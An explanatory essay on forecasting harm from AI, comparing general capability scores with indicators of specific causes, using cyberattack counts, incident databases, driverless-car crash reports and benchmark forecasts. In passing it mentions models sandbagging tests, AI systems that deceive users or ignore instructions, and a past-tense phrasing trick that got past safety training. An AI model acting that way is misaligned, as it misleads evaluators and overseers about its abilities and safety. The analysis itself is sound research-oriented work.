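# Forecasting harm from AI with general capability scores or with indicators of specific causes

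## Two ways to forecast harm from AI

Forecasting harm from artificial intelligence means estimating how often AI systems will contribute to a particular kind of damage, such as a computer break-in or a car crash. This harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of time or use. One method extrapolates from a general capability score, a single number that summarises an AI model's results on many tests. The other tracks specific indicators, each of which measures one cause of one kind of harm, or one step towards it.

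A forecaster can use a general capability score to predict how many damaging AI-assisted intrusions into organisations' computer systems will happen next year. The forecaster fits a curve relating the number of intrusions in each past year to the score of that year's best model, projects the best model's score for next year, and reads the predicted number of intrusions off the curve. For example, using invented numbers, if there were 1,000 damaging intrusions this year, the count has doubled with every 10-point rise in the score, and the best model's score is projected to rise by another 10 points, the forecast is 2,000 intrusions.

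A forecaster who works from specific indicators splits the same count into factors:

damaging intrusions = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that do damage

This year's 1,000 might come from 20,000 attempts, of which 10% succeeded and half of those did damage. If attempts rise to 30,000 and the success rate to 12%, the forecast is 1,800. Every factor needs its own data and its own projection, and errors in them multiply. But the forecast can also reflect changes unrelated to how capable the models are. If companies get much faster at repairing their software and only 6% of the 30,000 attempts succeed, the forecast drops to 900, while the forecast from the general score stays at 2,000 until the new counts come in.

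In practice, one factor can be high while another is low. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a Chinese-linked group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. According to The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input*, AI performed 80 to 90% of the operation, but the attackers gained access in only a "small number of cases". Both forecasting methods also start from a count of attacks, and sources disagree on how fast that count is growing. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reports that the security firm CrowdStrike saw AI-enabled attacks nearly double in a year, whereas Nairametrics' *AI cyberattacks surge 56%, cost businesses $6.04 million per breach* (2026) gives IBM's figure for growth as 56%.

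### From training to harm

The two methods measure different points on the same causal chain. The chain begins with computing power, data and years of research, which raise a model's general capability. That capability supports skill in particular domains, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). People or AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) then use the skill. Safeguards such as the model's refusals, the developer's monitoring of accounts, and software repairs on the target's side stop some of that use, and harm comes from the rest.

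A variable far back in this chain is distal, and one close to the outcome is proximate. These terms are relative, so exploit-writing skill is proximate compared with computing power but distal compared with the success rate of real intrusion attempts. A mediator is a variable through which an earlier cause produces its effect. If more capable models lead to more intrusions because they write better exploits, exploit-writing skill is a mediator. A forecaster who tracks the mediators and ignores general capability assumes full mediation, meaning that general capability affects the harm only through those mediators.

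Most measurements of the early links in the chain come from benchmarks, which are standardised tests that give every model the same set of tasks. For later links, the forecaster needs to know exposure, which is the amount of use, such as miles driven, conversations held or hours that agents spend running. Propensity, unlike capability, is how often a model does something harmful when it is able to.

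When a person causes the harm, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much AI increases that person's success at a task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people alone. A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing, and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If people score zero alone but succeed with AI, the ratio is infinite, and the paper treats this as a flag that the model has enabled people to do a task they couldn't do alone.

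### What a general score offers

The most obvious advantage of a general capability score is that it is already available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and scores any model with at least four benchmark results. A trial of uplift with human subjects can take months to plan, run and analyse, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, and by then developers have released newer models. A composite score is also less noisy than any single test, because a badly written question or a lucky run on one benchmark has less effect when the score combines dozens of them.

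There is also a statistical argument for using general capability scores. If all of a model's skills rise together, a separate test for each kind of harm adds little. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one weighted sum of benchmark scores, with every weight positive, accounts for about half of the variation among models.

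These figures make the general score look somewhat better than it is. Epoch AI's data for some benchmarks run from a 2019 model to models of late 2025, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Someone forecasting a year ahead cares about models released close together, which different tests may well rank differently.

Forecasts also depend on why skills have risen together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers pay to improve them all at once. Past benchmark scores look much the same in either world, but in the contingent world a general score stops tracking cyber skill once a developer shifts its spending. Epoch AI found mild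 evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker pattern in the data, which set apart Claude models from 2024 and 2025 that were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics.

The most interesting argument for the general score is that it may capture causes nobody has listed. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies. The Straits Times reports that the attacker used Claude Code for the intrusion and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data and choose the next targets. A forecaster who had picked exploit-writing as the indicator would have missed what the data analysis contributed. A general score also reflects skill at reading and sorting documents, so a forecast based on it could pick up some of that effect even if nobody had thought of it beforehand.

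Experts expect general progress in AI to increase losses from cybercrime, but they also expect losses to grow substantially if progress is slow. In a survey from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert predicted that losses reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly to 2030, and to $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. About half of the growth expected in the rapid case therefore also appears in the slow case. These forecasts cover all cyber-enabled crime, with or without AI, but they suggest that a forecast based only on general capability would leave out much of what causes these losses.

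### What specific indicators offer

Greater AI capability raises the risk of some harms more than others, and of some hardly at all. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares each harm to a gate of a certain height and each actor's resources to a ladder, to which AI adds rungs. Cyberattacks happen entirely on computers, so AI can supply most of what an attacker lacks. A nuclear weapon requires centrifuges and enriched uranium, which AI can explain but cannot supply. The effect of the same gain in intelligence therefore varies widely by actor and by harm.

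Test results are consistent with this. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which examines how models handle human rights in people's lives, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.09 points worse on safety, which is close to no change. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the smallest model caused damage as an AI agent on 7 of 20 tasks, and each of the four most capable models did so on 1. This is a correlation, as the paper acknowledges, and the models also differ in training data and safety training. Still, a forecaster who assumed that more capable models cause more damage would have predicted the opposite of what happened in that test.

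Specific indicators can also show a jump in one domain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). Most of those benchmarks measure the ability to exploit a known flaw, which is a separate skill from finding flaws. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In the causal chain, exposure may therefore explain as much of the rise as skill does. A forecaster who expects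 the spending to fall should predict a different number of vulnerabilities from one who attributes the rise to the model's ability.

Indicators measured closer to the harm can help people decide what to do about it. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches now begin with an exploited software flaw, and that such flaws have overtaken stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time. This tells a company to repair its software faster, which it could not learn from a five-point rise in a general capability score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues, about far larger harms, that combining distinct mechanisms into one variable hides their different causes and the places where someone could intervene.

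The drawback of using indicators of specific causes is that someone has to choose them, and may choose badly. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a compromise, a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. It uses a separate set of benchmarks for each domain, because the tests that predict biological risk may not be the ones that predict cyber risk. They have not fitted the regression to data.

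### Predicting a harm and preventing it

A variable such as a model's release date can predict a harm very well and still be useless for preventing it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of which tasks AI models prefer, measured 15 correlations between a general capability index and the models' choices, then repeated the analysis with six other measures, including release date. Of the 15 correlations, 14 kept their direction under all six. The paper rightly does not claim that any of the measures causes the trends, since changing a model's announced release date would not change its preferences.

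Statisticians distinguish E[H | S = s], the harm to expect after observing a score of s, from E[H | do(S = s)], the harm to expect after setting the score to s and letting everything else follow. Past data on scores and harms are enough to estimate the first if the relationship between them holds, but estimating the second requires an experiment or a defensible causal model.

Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, shows that AI capability can rise without a matching rise in harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for the surge one might expect after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributes to the closure of Freenom,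 a service that gave away web addresses. The effort of writing emails had probably never been what limited the amount of phishing.

A forecaster fitting a curve in early 2023 would have seen phishing and AI capability rising together and extrapolated both. The forecaster would have given no weight to free web addresses, because they had been available throughout and a factor that never varies cannot correlate with anything. Yet removing them seems to have affected phishing more than any change in the models did. Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow for another explanation, that criminals were slow to adopt the new tools, and it looks stronger now than when they wrote. Nairametrics reports that by 2026 IBM was attributing 17% of AI-driven attacks to AI-generated phishing and similar messages, and 45% to deepfake impersonation.

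A specific indicator can also predict harm even if changing it would not remove the cause. The number of software flaws that companies disclose might predict next year's intrusions quite well, but a government ban on disclosure would not fix any of the flaws.

### Test results and behaviour in use

Most of the numbers in either kind of forecast come from tests, and test results from before a system's release do not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts of the evidence up to December 2025, calls this the evaluation gap.

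They trace it to three weaknesses. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are named for, for instance because a model can use a shortcut to find the right answer in a multiple-choice test. Models can also underperform in tests, which is known as sandbagging. Second, even a sound benchmark score may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite adjusted language models to sound warmer, after which they became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original versions, so a forecast based on the general score would have been about the same before and after, even though the models' propensity to make such errors had risen. Third, no set of tests before release can cover every way in which a system might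 fail. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

A benchmark from the right domain narrows the gap but does not close it. Most cyber evaluations test isolated skills, and results from tests that let the model read a program's source code do not carry over reliably to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has built more realistic tests in which a model must work through a whole simulated network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts. But the exercise begins after the attacker has gained initial access, so the 60% success rate does not estimate how often a real attack from the outside would succeed.

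Records of actual attacks avoid the problem because they come from use, but they depend on how well attacks are detected. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI is adding to the speed and scale of cyberattacks but that its exact effect on their frequency remains unknown, partly because better detection could also increase the number of recorded attacks. A security firm that installs better sensors will log more intrusions even if attackers launch no more than before.

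## Deciding which harm rate to forecast

Press coverage can distort counts of almost any harm from AI, much as better sensors distort counts of cyberattacks. A forecaster therefore has to decide what to count, and whose count to use, before choosing between a general score and specific indicators. The forecast also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, California's records could disprove a forecast that driverless cars in the state will have fewer collisions per million miles in 2027 than in 2026. "Harm from AI will increase" is too vague to be useful, because two people who disagree about it could both claim to have been right about the same year.

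For most harms, nobody keeps records like California's. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), other safety-critical fields routinely forecast incidents, while the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. Most of the available counts come from databases of press reports. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies on human editors who check each submission. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically gathers news stories in several languages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the AI Incident Database as the more careful of the two but slower, and skewed towards English-language media and high-profile events. The OECD monitor has much broader coverage. It logged 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the 362 in the AI Incident Database for all of 2025.

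Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged these two databases with a third and removed the duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. More than two thirds of them appeared only in the OECD monitor. Companies themselves add very little to the public record. Allmendinger and colleagues could check the securities filings of the companies involved in 1,901 of the incidents, and the companies had reported 33 of them.

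### What goes into a count

A count of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that a harm enters the record

With invented numbers, two years might look like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of the system | 10 million | 25 million | × 2.5 |
| Harmful events per million uses | 20 | 12 | × 0.6 |
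| Harmful events in total | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Chance that an event enters the record | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 | × 1.33 |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 100 | × 2 |

Each use of the system became 40% less likely to end in harm, but total harm rose by half because people used the system much more. Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the system had become more dangerous to use. Harm per year and harm per use are both harm rates, and here they move in opposite directions. A hospital planning its staffing needs the yearly figure, while a regulator deciding whether a product is safe enough to stay on the market mostly needs the figure per use.

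A forecaster can't tell from the bottom row which of these explanations is true. Recorded incidents would also have doubled if use and reporting had stayed the same and each use had become twice as harmful. Knowing how much use grew helps only partly. Dividing the growth in incidents (2) by the growth in use (2.5) gives 0.8, which is the change in harm per use multiplied by the change in reporting, and the forecaster still has to separate those two. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as they get more attention. That share roughly corrects for press interest but doesn't account for the amount of use.

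General capability scores, the use of AI and press interest in it have all risen over the same years. A forecaster who fits a curve from scores to raw counts of reported harm will attribute the effects of all three to capability, and the forecast will go wrong when any of them changes pace. Specific indicators can let the forecaster account for exposure separately, but a check against press counts will still be affected by how likely the press is to report a harm.

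### Press records against mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case with a second, better record of incidents. Any company that tests autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and its autonomous mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used these reports to find out how much the AI Incident Database can show by itself.

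They took 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, which had generated 565 press reports. The overlap with the DMV's collision reports begins in January 2019. (The paper gives its length as 85 months, but the stated dates span only 74.) During the overlap, the press record has between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the DMV record has up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series is 0.123, so the press record accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in collisions. Press reports might have lagged behind collisions, so they also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, and none was statistically significant.

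The press record agrees with the other record only slightly more often than chance would predict, even on the broad state of a harm. Abraham and colleagues borrow from epidemiology to define six phases of a harm, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They assign each month to a phase using a rule based on the level of incidents and their recent trend. When they applied the rule to each record separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Its value here is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

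Part of that poor result comes from how the comparison was set up. In 46 of the 85 months the press record has no incidents, so the rule assigns "no evidenced occurrence". Those months could not match, because that phase never occurs in the DMV record. Of the other 39 months, 13 matched. The press record also includes some crashes outside California and some involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, which correspond poorly to reports on autonomous testing in one state. A comparison without these problems would probably find more agreement, but it seems unlikely to find much, because the DMV series shifts to a new level at five points and the press series shows only two of those shifts.

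Abraham and colleagues had mileage figures for December 2020 to November 2024, so they could calculate incidents per mile. The raw number of incidents was flat over those four years. Incidents per million autonomous miles fell by 0.023 a month, with a p-value of 0.274, meaning that if there were no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. They take this to suggest that growing deployment, rather than growing danger, explains the incident numbers. They may well be right, but the p-value doesn't establish it, because with so few incidents the test could easily have missed a real change in either direction.

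One label in the same analysis shows the problem with leaving out exposure. The mileage figures end before February 2025, which the rule labels "rapid expansion". The paper defines that phase as incidents growing faster than deployment, but it attributes this one to growing deployment.

Abraham and colleagues propose expert judgement as the remedy. They read the individual press reports themselves and identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after a crash in October 2023. This recovers something the statistics missed. But the turning points are changes in how much the cars drove, as they acknowledge, so they provide little evidence about the danger per mile. Abraham and colleagues had also analysed the DMV data, which makes this a weaker test than one with outside experts who hadn't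 seen it.

### Deepfakes and the missing denominator

For their second case, Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody collects an equivalent of mileage for deepfakes, so they built a substitute for exposure from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can mark projects with a star. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every two years. They also adjusted for press interest, using Google search data for the word "deepfake".

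The adjusted series jumps in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surge, and stays 0.43 standard deviations above the baseline for the remaining 43 months. The jump remains after changes to the half-life and to several other settings.

GitHub stars measure programmers' interest in the code, so this result can't show that each deepfake has been more likely to harm someone since March 2022. For fraud, the relevant exposure is roughly the number of fake calls and videos that reach people. If a commercial app lets a million people make deepfakes without visiting GitHub, use rises without a matching rise in stars, and the calculation counts the extra incidents as higher risk per deepfake. Trying other half-lives doesn't help, because every version uses the same stars. Abraham and colleagues accept this limit and interpret their phases here as patterns in reporting relative to the availability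 of tools.

Their full rule classifies the period since March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated", but they judged it "unmitigated" because they know of no intervention that has reduced the risk at a structural level. A forecaster could still use this series to extrapolate the number of deepfake incidents that reach the press, but not to predict how harm per deepfake would change if, say, phone companies began to screen calls.

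### Separate trends for harm and exposure

Analysts may be able to tell whether a harm is rising or falling even when nobody can measure its level. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) start from a question with a fixed form: how many harmful events occur in a given period among certain subjects with a certain opportunity to come to harm? The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure for two periods, divides harm by exposure to get harm per unit of exposure, and classifies the result by its two trends.

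| | Harm per unit of exposure falls | Harm per unit of exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

If either trend is too uncertain, the harm is "unclassifiable". Trends are useful because a steady bias cancels out. A database that records 5% of cases in both years gives the right ratio between the years, even though both counts are far too low. The ratio is wrong if the database records 5% in the first year and 10% in the second.

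Their main example concerns US users who turn to conversational AI about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a conversation in which the AI encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. There is no public count of these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to the estimated number of US users of all chatbots gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From test results OpenAI had published, they estimated that about 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying the conversations by these rates month by month gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

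Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The classification is "mitigating", even though 1.6 million more conversations went badly than the year before.

Almost all of this relies on OpenAI's figures about its own products. OpenAI measured its response rates on conversations that it describes as challenging, so the totals in the millions are probably too high. The direction of change is more believable than the totals, as long as the exaggeration was similar in both years. The paper also assumes that rival chatbots improved in step with ChatGPT, which matters more in 2025 because OpenAI's share of users had fallen from around 80% to around 60%. To allow for these doubts, the paper simulates the outcome many times, letting the harm estimates be off by a factor of 2 and the exposure estimates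 by a factor of 1.5. The simulations gave "mitigating" 58.6% of the weight, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. These percentages are rough guesses because the error factors are too.

The method does worse with deliberate harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried it on cyberattacks and deepfake scams and could classify neither, because attackers don't announce how often they try and failed attempts go unreported. The paper by Abraham and colleagues, which three of the same researchers worked on, puts deepfakes in a definite phase, but abstaining looks like the better answer with so little data. Anyone forecasting AI-assisted intrusions per attempt also needs a count of attempts, which the public record doesn't supply.

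### Extrapolating the incident count

Some forecasters extrapolate the number of incidents without adjusting for exposure. *AI Incident Forecasting*, the winning entry in a forecasting hackathon, predicted that AI incidents could increase 6 to 11 times within about five years. The team fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to yearly totals from the AI Incident Database. The model allows the trend to change in 2021 and gives recent years more weight. The team also kept the forecast from dipping where it considers a dip implausible. Time is the model's only input, so it serves as a proxy for capability, use and press coverage.

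Its median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, with a 90% interval of roughly 1,250 to 2,500 for 2030. The multiples of 6 and 11 come from dividing the ends of that interval by 215. The team describes 215 as the 2025 figure, but its table lists it as the total for 2024. The ends of the interval are about 4 and 8 times the 302 incidents that the model predicted for 2025.

The team also ran a backtest, in which the model forecast each year using only data from earlier years. It predicted 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024, while the actual counts in the database were 98, 149 and 215. The average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple baseline that scaled up a three-year average. But the baseline was closer in both 2022 and 2023, so the model's lower average error is due entirely to 2024. The prediction intervals covered the actual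 counts in all three years, but the team had tuned the intervals' width on those same years, which makes the coverage weaker evidence that the intervals are reliable.

Stanford HAI reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The 2025 total is 55% higher than the 2024 total and about a fifth higher than the model's median forecast, which has now been too low four years in a row. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites the same totals, along with 149 for 2023, as evidence of an "acceleration of documented harm". It doesn't adjust for growth in AI use, so the rise in documented incidents may not mean that AI caused more harm per use.

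Strictly speaking, the forecast is of how many entries the database's editors will add. Atherton (2026), an editor of the database, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the clusters in each batch partly reflect what the editors chose to research. About 15 of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed manipulated media around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

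The count also depends on how many incidents the editors can record. The entries that Atherton lists from August 2025 to July 2026 run from number 1153 to number 1618, or 466 in a year, and some are for much older events. To record 1,902 incidents from 2030 alone, the editors would have to work about four times as fast. They may do this with AI's help, but then the count would rise partly because AI had become better at finding incidents.

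The total also mixes harms with very different causes. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* reports that 179 of the 346 incidents in an early count for 2025 involved deepfake voices, videos or images. A forecast of the total is therefore largely a forecast of deepfakes that reach the news. It would be a poor guide to robotaxi crashes and a worse one to cybercrime, where the baseline losses come entirely from other sources.

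### What to write down first

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by recording five choices before making the forecast: the event, its severity, the denominator, the source and the allowance for late reports.

The definition of the event can change a count by orders of magnitude. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report on incidents with AI agents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects users' posts on X about AI systems that deceive people or ignore instructions, had more than 1,600 cases for 2026, according to Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*. From May to July, Atherton filed 11 new entries under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. All of these are counts of "AI incidents", so a forecast that doesn't specify which kind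 it means could match one count and be off by a factor of a thousand from another.

Severity matters because mild and severe versions of a harm can follow different trends. In the self-harm example, conversations that went badly rose by about two thirds. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for people who had come to harm, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, 1 victim remained for 2024 and 4 for 2025. That is a fourfold rise, but the counts are too small to fit a trend to, and some harms are too rare to count at all.

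A good denominator rises and falls with the opportunity for harm. For scams that use cloned voices, the number of people scammers call would be far more informative than the number who own a phone. Phone ownership is easier to use, but it barely changes from year to year, so dividing by it just reproduces the trend in the count. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a crude estimate of the number of people called would help.

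The forecaster should use a mandatory record as the source where one exists. If only press reports are available, the forecaster should at least keep the same database and search terms throughout, because changing either one changes the chance that a harm is recorded.

Because some incidents are reported late, the most recent year always looks better than it was. The early count of 346 incidents for 2025 later became 362, and the 215 for 2024 that went into the hackathon model had become 233 by the time of the Stanford report. The autonomous-vehicle incidents took 170 days on average to enter the record, but the delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies that half arrive within about 17 days and one in ten takes more than a year. A forecast also needs a rule for dating incidents, because databases don't always record when the harm began. Allmendinger and colleagues had a start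 date for 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents and used the database's listing date for the other 865.

A complete specification for driverless cars is the number of collisions that injure at least one person per million autonomous miles driven in California in 2027, calculated from the companies' mandatory reports to the DMV as they stand on 30 June 2028.

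## Forecasting from a general capability score

Most published work on general capability scores is about building and forecasting the score, not converting it into a harm rate.

### Condensing many tests into one score

One method starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the variation among the models. A model's value for that sum is its first principal component, or PC-1. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which PC-1 accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. In a similar analysis by Epoch AI, it accounted for about half, so the share depends a lot on which models and benchmarks are included. PC-1 stops rising once models reach the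 maximum score on every benchmark in the table.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, need no benchmarks. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare two models' responses and choose the one they prefer. The rating system then gives each model a number R such that

chance that users prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model with an Elo rating 100 points above another's should win about 64% of their comparisons. Elo has no maximum, so it can't saturate, but a rating only has meaning relative to the other models in the pool. The rating also measures what users like, which may include an answer's tone as well as its quality.

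The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, which researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The steeper the slope, the faster scores rise with capability, and the narrower the range of capability over which they rise.

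Two real tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty but very different slopes. The table adds an invented third test that is harder than both, and shows the scores to expect from two models. (The percentages for the real tests are Epoch AI's, from unrounded slopes, so recalculating them can give a result one point off.)

| Test | Difficulty | Slope | Model A (capability 140) | Model B (capability 150) |
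|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 39% | 59% |
| ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 0.21 | 25% | 72% |
| Invented test | 160 | 0.15 | 5% | 18% |

The same 10-point gap in capability produces a gap of 20 percentage points on the first test, 47 on the second and 13 on the third.

In practice, a model's capability has to be estimated from its scores. Rearranging the formula gives C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α, where p is the score. If model A had been tested only on WeirdML and scored 39%, its estimated capability would be 139.8. If model B had been tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72%, its estimated capability would be 149.9. The index can therefore compare models that have no test in common.

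It can do so only because other models have taken both tests, which lets the fit estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the first version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no data on dates or computing power, but the estimated capability of the best models still rose in roughly a straight line over time.

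### Testing six ways to predict a benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues tested whether a general score helps to predict how later models will do on particular benchmarks. They started from either a model's release date or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The direct route fits an S-shaped curve from this input to the benchmark score. The two-step routes fit a straight line from the input to a general score, either PC-1 or Elo, and then an S-shaped curve from that score to the benchmark score. Each input can be used directly, through PC-1 or through Elo, so there are six routes.

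Pimpale and colleagues used results from 38 models on six benchmarks, which cover areas such as mathematics, science and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. In an expanding-window backtest, they fitted each route to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. To keep the test fair, they left the benchmark they were predicting out of PC-1.

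They scored the full routes only on frontier models, meaning models that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had beaten. The table shows the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

| General score in between | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
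| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The most accurate method predicted PC-1 from the date and then the benchmark score from PC-1, with an error of about 8 percentage points. Compared with using no general score, using PC-1 cut the error by about a third for forecasts from the date and by about an eighth for forecasts from compute. Using Elo as the general score improved forecasts from the date but made forecasts from compute much worse.

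PC-1 probably helped because it allowed better use of past data. The direct route fits its curve only to frontier models, of which there are few. The two-step route needs frontier models only for the straight line, and can fit the curve to all models. PC-1 can't have added information about the future, because the forecaster knew only a future model's date or compute.

Each test group had so few frontier models that a difference like that between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be noise. Some test periods were as short as two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead, which are what most people preparing for harm from AI need.

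### The forecasts for 2026

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. This method was second-best in the backtest, but nearly every frontier model had a public Elo rating, while many lacked benchmark results and most developers had stopped publishing training compute.

One target was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort put into the tools and prompts around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with a simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. There were therefore two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with the simple set-up and 87% with the best.

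The first forecast was about 23 points too low, and the second was about 6 points too high. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) reports a run in which all models used the same basic software, and Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%. The best score with any set-up that month was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

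The gap between the two set-ups was only about 4 points, while Pimpale and colleagues had expected 33. The comparison is imperfect because the top models in the February run used a lot of reasoning before answering, and the simple set-up behind the forecast didn't use this extra computation. But that reasoning probably also explains the small gap, since newer models could do on their own much of what elaborate software had done for older ones. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for this trend and might be too conservative.

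The benchmark was also faulty. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because one of its models often failed them, and found that 59.4% had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved all the others would score around 84%. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 100%, and its forecast of 87% was higher than a model could easily reach through good programming alone.

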